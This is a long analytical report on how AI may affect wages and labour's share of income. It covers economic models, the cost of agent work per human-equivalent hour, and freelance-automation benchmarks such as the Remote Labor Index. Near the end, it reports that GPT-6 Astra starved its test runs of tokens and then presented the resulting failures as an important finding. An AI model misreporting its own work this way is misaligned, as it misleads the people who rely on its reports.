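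Companies may also lose more than they gain by working with people. Patel suggested that companies will one day organise production around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms no person can read. Trammell agreed, and compared this to a problem that slows automation today. Employers now hesitate to give AI nine-tenths of a job if its mistakes would spoil the whole, and they might later hesitate to give a person the last tenth for the same reason. If briefing an employee and checking her work took half a machine-hour, the company would gain nothing by hiring her, even for free.

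Other commenters on Tabarrok's essay asked why there are fewer horses than there used to be if comparative advantage is so reliable. He had answered in a follow-up essay that engines could replace horses completely, whereas people can use new technology themselves, own the machines, and spend the proceeds on things that other people make. The first part of this answer assumes that AI will fall short of AGI. The last part raises the possibility that customers will want some things only from a person.

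### Physical work as a bottleneck

Robots may lag so far behind reasoning machines that people remain necessary for some physical tasks. Roboticists have a name for the pattern, Moravec's paradox: what people find effortless, such as walking across a cluttered room or folding a shirt, often takes a machine far more computing than mathematics does. Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace any kind of work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops that assumption for at least one essential physical task. Output in his version is

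Y = A·C^(1−β)·P^β

where C is the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work. Machines eventually do all the cognitive work, so C grows with compute, while P is limited by the number of people. As in Barnett's formula, the exponents fix how income is divided, so labour's share settles at β and stays there, however much compute the economy has.

The workers who do the physical tasks could become very rich. With β = 0.3, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output about 25-fold. These workers still receive 30% of output, so if their number has not changed, each worker's pay also rises about 25-fold.

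The result holds only if robots can never do the work. If they can do it with some finite amount of compute, however large, growing compute eventually makes them worth using, and labour's share of income goes to zero, as in Restrepo's model. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With β at a half and compute growing 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. In between, people receive half of all income. The dates are only illustrative, because the example has only about half a million workers. They are also very sensitive to the growth rate. If compute kept tripling every year, as in 2025, the interval would shrink from about 80 years to about 15. Better robot software would shorten it further.

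In this model, though, all the income that labour keeps goes to physical work, so an accountant gets a share only by moving to a physical job. If many people make that move, the added competition lowers pay. In Bara's formula with β = 0.3, doubling the number of physical workers cuts each one's earnings by 38%. People who cannot do physical work, for instance because of age or disability, get nothing from the bottleneck.

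The closest equivalent for intellectual work is probably legal rather than physical. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, told Patel that a company hiring a lawyer is also paying for somebody who is licensed and will answer for the result. A rule that only a person may sign an audit or decide a court case creates a bottleneck, however well a machine could do the work. Trammell expects such rules to be transitional, because societies have often changed whom they trust with which decisions, and those that let machines decide may outcompete the rest. The rules could still last for somebody's whole career. But requiring a human signature protects the job of signing more than the research and drafting behind it, and one lawyer can sign a great deal of work.

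### Goods that need a person

A concert by human musicians needs human musicians, however well a robot can play. Economists call such things human-intrinsic goods, because customers value them partly for the fact that a person provides them. Trammell works out how much of the economy they could come to occupy in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines consumers whose satisfaction depends on the quantity of machine-made goods, K, and of human services, L:

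u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

The formula does not favour labour. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so people could live well without any human services. The next step is to find prices. Consumers will pay for one more unit of each thing in proportion to the satisfaction it adds, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. Multiplying these by the quantities gives the relative spending on each, and labour's share of income is

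L·e^−L / (L·e^−L + 10K·e^−K)

Since the number of people is limited, L stays fixed, say at 1. Human services then always count for 0.37 in this formula, while spending on machine-made goods changes as they become plentiful:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Relative spending on them | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 99% |

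Labour's share rises because the value people place on one more machine-made good falls faster than the quantity of those goods grows. Between the last two rows, the quantity doubles, but the value of one more unit falls by a factor of about 150. Almost anyone who already has enough cars, clothes and food would rather have a concert ticket than a second supply of the same goods.

Human services are also a luxury in this economy. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person, anyone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services. The people who sell them therefore depend on fairly well-off customers.

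Trammell built the example to show that labour's share could stay high, but he doubts that it will. One reason is that other things in limited supply, such as beaches, minerals, historical objects and patented products, could absorb the spending instead of human services. Spending could also go to things people buy to beat their rivals, such as weapons, advertising or legal services, because a side that doubles its spending pushes its opponents to do the same. At present, mining accounts for 1.2% of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6%.

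Another reason is that human services take up the customer's time. Trammell changes the formula to u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^−K) + L, where L is now the fraction of time that a person spends on human services and N measures the quality of what machines offer. Each additional hour with a human performer adds 1 to u and subtracts N(1 − e^−K). If machine entertainment is plentiful and twice as good (N = 2), the hour subtracts nearly 2, so the customer would turn it down even if it were free. He gives the example of riders who prefer driverless taxis and would not switch to a human driver for a free ride.

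His most persuasive reason is that new products keep attracting people's spending. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula, with horses, cheese and yurts in place of machine-made goods, to predict that people would eventually have enough of those and spend the rest of their income on singers. People now have far more of everything, but singers still receive almost none of their spending, because inventors kept creating things like cars and telephones that no number of horses could replace. AGI would speed up invention. A famous name doesn't offer much protection either. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, mostly because other companies developed new drinks.

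Trammell also thinks wealth will concentrate among people who would rather invest than consume. If the richest compete over who owns the most, and machines can build more machines without human help, that competition creates no demand for human services.

Imas is more hopeful in *What will be scarce?* He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but expects that as machines make goods cheaper, people will spend much of the money they save on what he calls the relational sector: education, care, therapy, hospitality and other services in which the human being is part of what the customer buys. He points to earlier shifts between sectors, such as the fall in the share of American workers who farm from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes, which change what people want, and the rest to changes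 in relative prices. Imas adds that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the ratio is considerably higher for restaurants, entertainment and education.

He also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints, some made by a person and some with AI. The researchers varied how many copies supposedly existed. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated one by 21%. People did pay extra for human origin, but the experiment measured the pleasure of owning something that nobody else can have, which a maths lesson or a visit from a nurse does not offer in the same way. His opening example is Starbucks, which has gone back to hiring more baristas after finding that it had automated too much. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), however, the company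 said it will use AI where that "helps partners [employees] deliver exceptional craft".

Imas objects to Trammell's example of singers because performers are a tiny part of the relational sector, whose main categories already employ nearly 50 million Americans. In a comment under the essay, Trammell replied that since the Dark Ages rich people have spent more on human services than poor people have, yet societies have become hundreds of times richer without shifting their spending to human performers. The spending of today's billionaires therefore doesn't show what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich and have new products to choose from.

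Trammell's argument about the distant future seems stronger, since Imas does not explain why invention should stop drawing spending away. Over the next few decades, Imas's broader category matters more. But his 50 million workers include many whom employers hire because no machine can yet do the job, so the total does not show how many customers would insist on a person if a machine could do it. Imas acknowledges that nobody has the necessary data, and he would like researchers to ask people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human at each step.

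Even if he is right, a profession may keep its jobs and lose its high pay. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that the effect of automation depends on which part of a job it removes. Imas summarises two of the paper's cases. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks, and the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, with fewer people qualified to do it. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, so more people could do the job, employment grew and wages fell. Imas imagines a doctor whose machine does everything except tell the patient the diagnosis and offer support. Medicine would then be more like warehouse work than bookkeeping. Patients might still insist on a human, but many kind and sensible people could do that part of the job without ten years of training, and they would compete for it.

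### Can wages keep rising as labour's share falls?

Pay can still rise if labour's share falls, and Autor and Kausik try to establish when it does. They start from the identity that the average wage equals labour's share, λ, times output per hour of work. Automation that lowers λ therefore raises the wage only if output per hour grows by more than enough to offset the fall. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the value of λ that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour worked. Under a further condition on how output responds to λ, wages have a single peak, so automation raises them until λ falls to that value and lowers them after that.

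All twelve countries in their data lie above the peak. They find that American wages rise by about 2.4% when labour's share falls by 1% (from 60% to 59.4%, for example). From this they calculate that the falling share contributed 16% of American wage growth. More capital and better technology account for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

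Extending the line to near-complete automation would be a mistake, because the wage is zero by definition when labour's share, λ, is zero. A simplified version of their calculation shows where the effect reverses. In this version, output per hour is k^(1−λ), where k is the capital per hour worked, set at 180 dollars, roughly what their American figures imply. The wage is 4.8 when labour's share is 60%, peaks at about 12.7 when the share is near 20%, then falls to 6.9 at a share of 5% and 1.7 at a share of 1%. Their fitted equation also reverses at a share of about a fifth, although the data behind it come nowhere near that level.

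Capital is unlikely to stay fixed in the meantime. If k grew a hundredfold, a 1% share would pay workers 163 in this calculation, far more than they earn at the start. So the theorem does not imply that full automation makes workers poor. As in Barnett's model, much depends on whether capital accumulates fast enough.

Unlike the theorem, the estimates also depend on the units used to measure capital. If k is in thousands of dollars, so that 180 becomes 0.18, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, a falling labour share lowers wages from the start, even though the economy hasn't changed. The formula assumes that automation doesn't affect general productivity, which can be true in one set of units and false in another. The 16% figure is therefore much less reliable than its precision suggests. Autor and Kausik also warn that if labour's share falls because a few companies gain market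 power, wages fall.

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that it raises wages if the ease of substituting it for workers stays below a certain threshold, and lowers them above it. Yango considers that threshold implausibly high compared with existing estimates, but those estimates come from economies where machines could do only part of what people do. They may not apply to AGI, which by definition could easily be substituted for workers.

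### Cheaper thinking and the demand for it

The most optimistic argument is that, while machines still need people for part of the work, greater efficiency may increase demand for intellectual work. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Tabarrok notes that when books became cheap to print, people bought so many more that the number of authors grew, even though each author could reach hundreds of times as many readers. Cheap software could have a similar effect. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes programs for a single person or a temporary purpose that nobody would have paid to develop at the old price.

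Economists measure how buyers respond to price by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. As a product gets cheaper, total spending on it rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

For workers this is not quite enough, because some of the spending goes to the machine. The tax advisers whose $1,000 cases shrank from ten hours to four needed 2.5 times as many cases to keep their income. If the machine costs almost nothing and the price falls to $400, an elasticity of 1 is enough. At an elasticity of 1.5 the advisers would have 58% more work than before, and at 0.5 they would have 37% less. But if the machine adds $100 to the bill, the price falls only to $500, and the elasticity must be above 1.3. In general, if hourly pay stays the same, total spending on human work rises when sales grow by a larger factor than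 the human hours per sale shrink.

The more of the job a machine does, the more demand must grow to keep the same amount of human work. It must grow tenfold when the machine does 90% of the job and a hundredfold at 99%. At 100%, no increase in demand helps, because machines will prepare every tax return, however many clients want. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore limits the Jevons argument to occupations where demand for the output is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the workers.

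Today's productivity gains require a smaller increase in demand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found gains of mostly 15–30% in real workplaces. Programmers who produce 25% more per hour can keep working the same hours if customers want 25% more software, which does not seem far-fetched.

The same logic applies within a single job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models how workers divide their time and shows that someone who becomes better at a task spends more time on it only if doing more of it can replace other tasks in the job. If the job needs a fixed amount of each task, the worker finishes that one sooner and moves on to the others. A lawyer with an AI drafting tool may therefore spend much more or much less time drafting than before, so that time is a poor measure of how good the tool is.

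Demand also becomes less elastic as a market saturates. Bessen (2018) studied American textiles from 1810, steel from 1860 and cars from 1910. In each industry, demand was highly elastic at first, and employment grew while machines made workers more productive. Later, demand became inelastic and employment fell, though machines were still raising productivity. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so they bought more as prices fell. Once they had plenty, further price cuts increased sales only slightly.

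Patel and Imas suspect that software is still at the early stage and that food left it long ago. There is probably large unmet demand for legal advice and tutoring too, since many people go without them because of the price. There is probably much less for services such as statutory audits, which companies buy because they must. But these are guesses. Imas told Patel that economists do not know the elasticities, and *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* also treats how software demand will respond as an open empirical question.

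## What does machine work cost compared with a person's?

The argument that pay will collapse depends on machine work being cheap as well as good. AI suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, rather than by the hour. Nobody knows in advance how many tokens a job will take or whether the result will be usable. To compare the bill with a wage, we have to convert it into a cost per human-equivalent hour, which is what an employer spends to get the work that a skilled person would do in an hour.

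### From tokens to an hour of work

The conversion needs four numbers: the cost of one attempt (a), the cost of having a person check it (c), the chance that it succeeds (p) and the hours a skilled person would need for the same task (h). Then

cost per human-equivalent hour = (a + c) / (p·h)

Dividing by p, the agent's success rate, accounts for failures, since an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, discusses this kind of measure in a July 2026 note and credits Erol and colleagues with the version that leaves out the cost of checking.

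Suppose an engineer who charges $120 an hour takes ten hours to complete a programming task, for a total of $1,200. In one attempt at the same task, an agent reads 2 million new tokens at $8 per million, rereads 50 million stored tokens at 20 cents per million, and writes 600,000 tokens at $40 per million. The attempt costs $16 + $10 + $24 = $50. If half of all attempts succeed, each success costs $100 on average. That is $10 for each hour the engineer would have worked, or a twelfth of the engineer's rate.

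But the employer does not know which attempts succeeded. If an engineer needs two hours to check each one, every attempt costs another $240, and each success costs $580, or $58 an hour. Free tokens would lower that only to $48 an hour, while raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would lower it to $36.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an agent that misunderstands a task may misunderstand it every time. A cautious employer might therefore allow one attempt and give the task to the engineer if it fails. The average cost would be $50 + $240 + half of the engineer's $1,200, or $890, which is still about a quarter less than using the engineer alone. On these figures, one attempt saves money on average if its chance of success is above 24%.

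### Are the best agents becoming more expensive?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the hourly costs of AI agents from a chart that METR had published with its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. The chart showed how each model's time horizon grew as METR allowed it to spend more on each task. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The line for people was almost straight, because eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one. The lines for the models rose steeply and then flattened, so extra spending eventually added very little to their time horizons.

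Ord calculated an hourly cost for each model by dividing the spending by the time horizon it achieved. A software engineer cost about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 an hour at its most efficient task length, but $350 an hour on its longest tasks, which were about an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Some models were far cheaper, such as xAI's Grok 4, which cost 40 cents an hour at its most efficient task length. These figures don't include the cost of checking the work.

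Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially, and that practical use would fall further behind METR's headline results. He compared such models to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical. He also warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on the older o1, and might be several times too high.

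A critic replied in 2026 by working out what each of METR's test runs cost. Successful runs on tasks close to a model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share had not risen across successive leading models. The critic then counted a run as a success only if it also cost less than 1/32 of what a person would have cost. Time horizons still doubled about every three months.

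The two results differ because they measure different things. Ord's figure starts from the spending limit a model needs to reach a given time horizon, while the critic's is the amount a typical successful run used. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. Much of the benefit of a higher limit comes from tasks of four hours or more, where a few successes raise the model's overall estimated time horizon. Ord's method in effect divides the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours.

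The critic's measure is the better guide for an employer deciding whether to use an agent on work the agent can already do, but it understates the cost. It leaves out failed runs, and agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. At Ord's $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60. If failures are as common and as expensive as successes, the cost doubles to $7.20, still a small fraction of the engineer's pay. Ord's concern applies better to abilities that a model has only just acquired and shows only at great expense, as with o3's record score on ARC-AGI.

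### The falling price of a fixed ability

AI abilities that are expensive at first soon become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related argument by Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of those tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Developers had trained smaller models on larger models' worked solutions and taught models to reason in fewer words, and chips had improved.

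*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that costs fall five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Estimates for single tests vary much more. The slowest estimate in *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* is that the cost of one set of programming exercises halves every 2.4 months, a fall of about thirtyfold a year.

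Gundlach and colleagues add that the best performance keeps getting more expensive. So Ord could be right that each new ability costs more at launch than the last one did, even as last year's abilities become cheap. This offers little comfort to anyone whose pay depends on machines being expensive. Even if o3's work cost $350 an hour at first, a five- to tenfold annual fall would bring it below the engineer's $120 within six to eight months.

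These rates come from benchmarks and probably overstate how fast the price of useful work has fallen. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A cheap model that matches last year's best on a test may therefore need more checking in real work.

### Prices in late 2026

In November 2026 the two highest-ranked models cost the same. Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Eight days later OpenAI cut its flagship's price to the same level with GPT-6.2 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes a price war in which professionals readily switch to a cheaper model that performs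 as well.

Token prices alone can mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, it charged two and a half times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the new model needed only a third as many tokens for programming tasks, so the cost per task was about the same. On a broader set of tests, the token savings were too small to offset the higher price.

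Costs per task have fallen faster than token prices. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's cost at $3.26 per task in the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6.1 Sol, released less than four weeks later, scored one point lower and cost $0.72 per task. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of its cost per task, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Costs fell much faster over this period than Epoch AI estimates, though eleven weeks of one company's launches are weak evidence of the long-run rate.

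The cost also depends on how much reasoning the customer tells a model to do. Franzen reports figures from FrontierCode, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same at its maximum setting but averaged $12.82 per task, even though its tokens cost half as much. Fable's cost rose to $44.70 per task at its maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the next setting down.

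Fable reportedly scored 49% on this test, at a setting between those two. Its attempts cost $6.72 each, so if 40% were acceptable, each acceptable change would cost about $17, or eight minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. The engineer would probably need longer than that to work out which 40% to accept.

### Why long tasks and checking can cost so much

In 2025 Ord also proposed a simple model of how agents fail. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing irreparably in each hour's worth of work, however much it has already done. If its time horizon is T hours, it succeeds on a task of t hours with probability 0.5^(t/T), so it needs 2^(t/T) attempts on average. A person's cost grows in proportion to the task's length, but the agent's cost per success grows exponentially, because longer tasks need more attempts as well as more work in each attempt.

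Gus Hamilton later reanalysed METR's data and found that the risk of failure probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. His formula for the number of attempts is 2^((t/T)^k), where t is the task's length, T is the agent's time horizon, and k is between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models he examined. Ord has said Hamilton is probably right. Compared with assuming a constant risk, the formula gives a similar number of attempts for tasks near the time horizon and far fewer for tasks several times as long, where there is little data.

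As in the example above, the table assumes that tokens cost $5 per hour of work attempted, the engineer costs $120 an hour, and checking takes a fifth as long as the task. The time horizon is ten hours, and k is 0.7 in the cases where the risk decreases.

| Task length | Engineer | Agent, constant risk | The same with checking | Agent, falling risk | The same with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
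| 10 hours | $1,200 | $100 | $580 | $100 | $580 |
| 20 hours | $2,400 | $400 | $2,320 | $310 | $1,790 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $3,200 | $18,560 | $1,250 | $7,200 |
| 80 hours | $9,600 | $102,400 | $594,000 | $7,800 | $45,000 |

If the agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task, the agent is cheaper than the engineer for tasks of up to about 46 hours without checking, or about 20 hours with it. If the risk falls as the task goes on, the agent is cheaper even at 80 hours without checking, but checking all the failed attempts raises the cost to nearly five times the engineer's. With constant risk and checking, a tenfold cut in token prices moves the break-even point only from about 20 hours to 23, whereas doubling the agent's time horizon moves it to 41.

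A sensible manager would divide a two-week project into shorter tasks rather than pay for 256 attempts at it. Four ten-hour pieces, each checked before the next begins, cost 4 × $580 = $2,320, compared with $18,560 for a single 40-hour task, although somebody has to specify the pieces and fit them together. Some work is hard to divide because the difficult part is deciding what the pieces should be. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon could do the whole task for the same $2,320 without anybody dividing it, and if time horizons double every three months, a ten-hour horizon grows to 40 hours in six months. The table is therefore a poor guide to which tasks will be too expensive for agents in a few years.

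The cost of checking is more persistent because it is mostly somebody's wage. Checking is cheap where a computer can do it, as with a Lean proof or a program with thorough tests, which probably helps explain why coding agents found paying customers early. It is expensive where only an expert can tell a good answer from a plausible one. METR points out in its note that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. At 95%, a client may still have to check every answer, a cost that disappears at 100%.

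The need for checking often does not protect professional pay. In the ten-hour example, a success takes $100 of tokens and four hours of checking. If the engineer's hourly wage is w dollars, the task costs 10w by hand and 100 + 4w with the agent, so the agent is cheaper at any wage above about $17 an hour. Engineers who agreed to work for less than $120 an hour would also lower the cost of checking, so they would have to accept less than about $17 to win the whole task back. Above that wage, they would keep four hours of work out of ten, as the tax advisers did.

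A person is cheaper than the machine at any wage only if supervising the machine takes at least as long as doing the work. That is true in the 40-hour row under both assumptions, since each attempt takes eight hours to check and a success needs at least six attempts, or 48 hours of checking. The person would be cheaper there even if tokens were free.

### When the AI bill exceeds the salary

Some employers already spend more on machines than on the people who use them. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said in April 2026 that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). A software engineer in Stockholm thought he probably spent more than his salary on Claude, and Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for the year. Researchers at OpenAI use about $600 of tokens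 a day on average, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Their spending on coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

These bills do not show that machines cost more than people for the same work. At $10 per human-equivalent hour, the example's figure excluding checking, $600 a day buys 60 hours of work. The researchers are more like managers with large staffs than employees with an expensive tool. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a fleet of 100 coding agents that cost about $13,000 each for a month, or about $3,000 each when optimised. An agent running day and night at those prices would cost about $18 or $4 an hour, though these figures do not measure how much useful work it would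 do in that time.

Companies can also spend heavily on AI work that nobody needed. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, which rewarded employees for spending. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reports that Amazon and Meta later dropped their leaderboards. A senior Uber executive said the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost, and the company limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. In October, Capelouto (2026), in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn*, cited two consultancies' reports as evidence that companies had moved from asking whether AI works to asking whether they could sustain the spending.

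Landymore also suggests that tokens may never be this cheap again, because suppliers sell them at a loss to attract customers. Ending those losses could raise the price of the newest models. But an existing ability would become more expensive for long only if price increases outpaced the five- to tenfold yearly fall in its price.

Most companies spend very little on AI compared with what they pay their staff. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, reports data from Ramp, which handles business expenses, showing that the top 1% of firms spend $7,500 per employee a month on AI. That is $90,000 a year, as much as many professionals earn. The median firm spends $11.38 per employee a month, which would buy less than six minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. The price of tokens can hardly be what stops such a firm from replacing its staff.

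## Can current models do whole jobs or only parts of them?

A firm that spends $11 a month per employee on AI may keep its staff because AI cannot do their jobs. Models have now proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, but the statement of a theorem, unlike most assignments, contains everything the solver needs.

Office work rarely arrives like that. Suppose a manager asks an analyst why sales fell in Spain. She has to learn that the Spanish office changed how it records returns in March, and that the manager really wants to know whether to close it. She has to notice when a chart is accurate but misleading. She is also accountable for mistakes, which is partly why the manager does not redo her work. A model might do every calculation in her report better than she can and still be unable to replace her, because it lacks the context, misjudges the quality of its own work, or leaves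 nobody responsible for the result.

### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct test of whether AI can complete paid work from start to finish is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built with the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects. Freelancers on Upwork had already done most of them for clients. The freelancers' prices add up to $143,991. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but some took more than 100 hours, which raises the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours. The projects include making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, writing a new arrangement of a song, and producing a floor plan and bathroom renderings from a scanned plan and site photos.

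An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. An evaluation takes about 11 minutes on average, and the evaluators agree with each other 94.4% of the time. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

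When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. Freelancers had earned $1,720 in total for those six, or about $287 each, less than half the average price per project. OpenAI's GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

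By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had tested it on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the 8.3% of the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8. The missing projects probably make little difference, because they were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now give Fable 15.8%.

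Some of the rise may come from better working conditions for the agents. The first agents had one hour and $30 per project. In July 2026, agents had 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable because its tokens cost more. Each agent also revised its drafts after a second agent criticised them as a demanding client would. Better conditions cannot explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%. Opus 4.8 had the same setup as Fable, apart from the budget, and scored half as much. If Fable had spent its full $150 on every attempt, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, about 50% more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost was lower, because the testers set the limit so that most attempts would finish below it.

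The RLI is harder than ordinary freelance work in that it requires matching another professional's work. A second professional given the same brief would presumably not do so every time, so a human might also score below 100%. The selection of projects also counts against AI. Evaluators must be able to see or hear the result in a web browser, which favours video, design and 3D modelling over writing and programming, where models are better. On the other hand, the test leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires talking to a client or working in a team.

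### Why AI cannot yet grade this work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. Its developers adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as people had. Then they tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
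|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If a company had relied on this judge to approve GPT-5.5's work, at least 65% of the approved work would have been unacceptable. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still track progress, but a client needs to know whether a particular floor plan is usable.

GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows why the AI judge was so lenient. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. Current agents are weak at operating such programs, so the AI judge has much the same weaknesses as the agent it is judging, and for now somebody who knows the work has to check it.

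The results also show that time horizons are a limited measure of what agents can do. On RLI projects, the models' success rates rose slightly with the length of the work. An agent can finish digital art in minutes that would take a professional hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly. Formulas in which an agent's costs rise steeply on long tasks therefore suit programming better than this mixture of work, and freelancers cannot assume that big projects are safer from automation than small ones.

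All these scores predate the models released in the autumn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents fail on the RLI partly because they use software clumsily, so the July rates probably understate what they could do by the end of 2026.

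### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Employees are supposed to know much that nobody has written down, whereas freelancers work from a written brief. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand over part of his job to AI agents early in 2026. He chose three tasks that people at the organisation had done, and the agents failed all of them. Ho expected this to change before the end of the decade.

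Epoch AI has since turned his experiment into a regular test with five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research. People grade each result against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

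The typical mistakes had little to do with the kind of problem-solving tested in mathematics contests. When GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human employee would probably have suspected the token limit first. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to learn from, but it crammed so much into a graphic that readers would have struggled to find the point.

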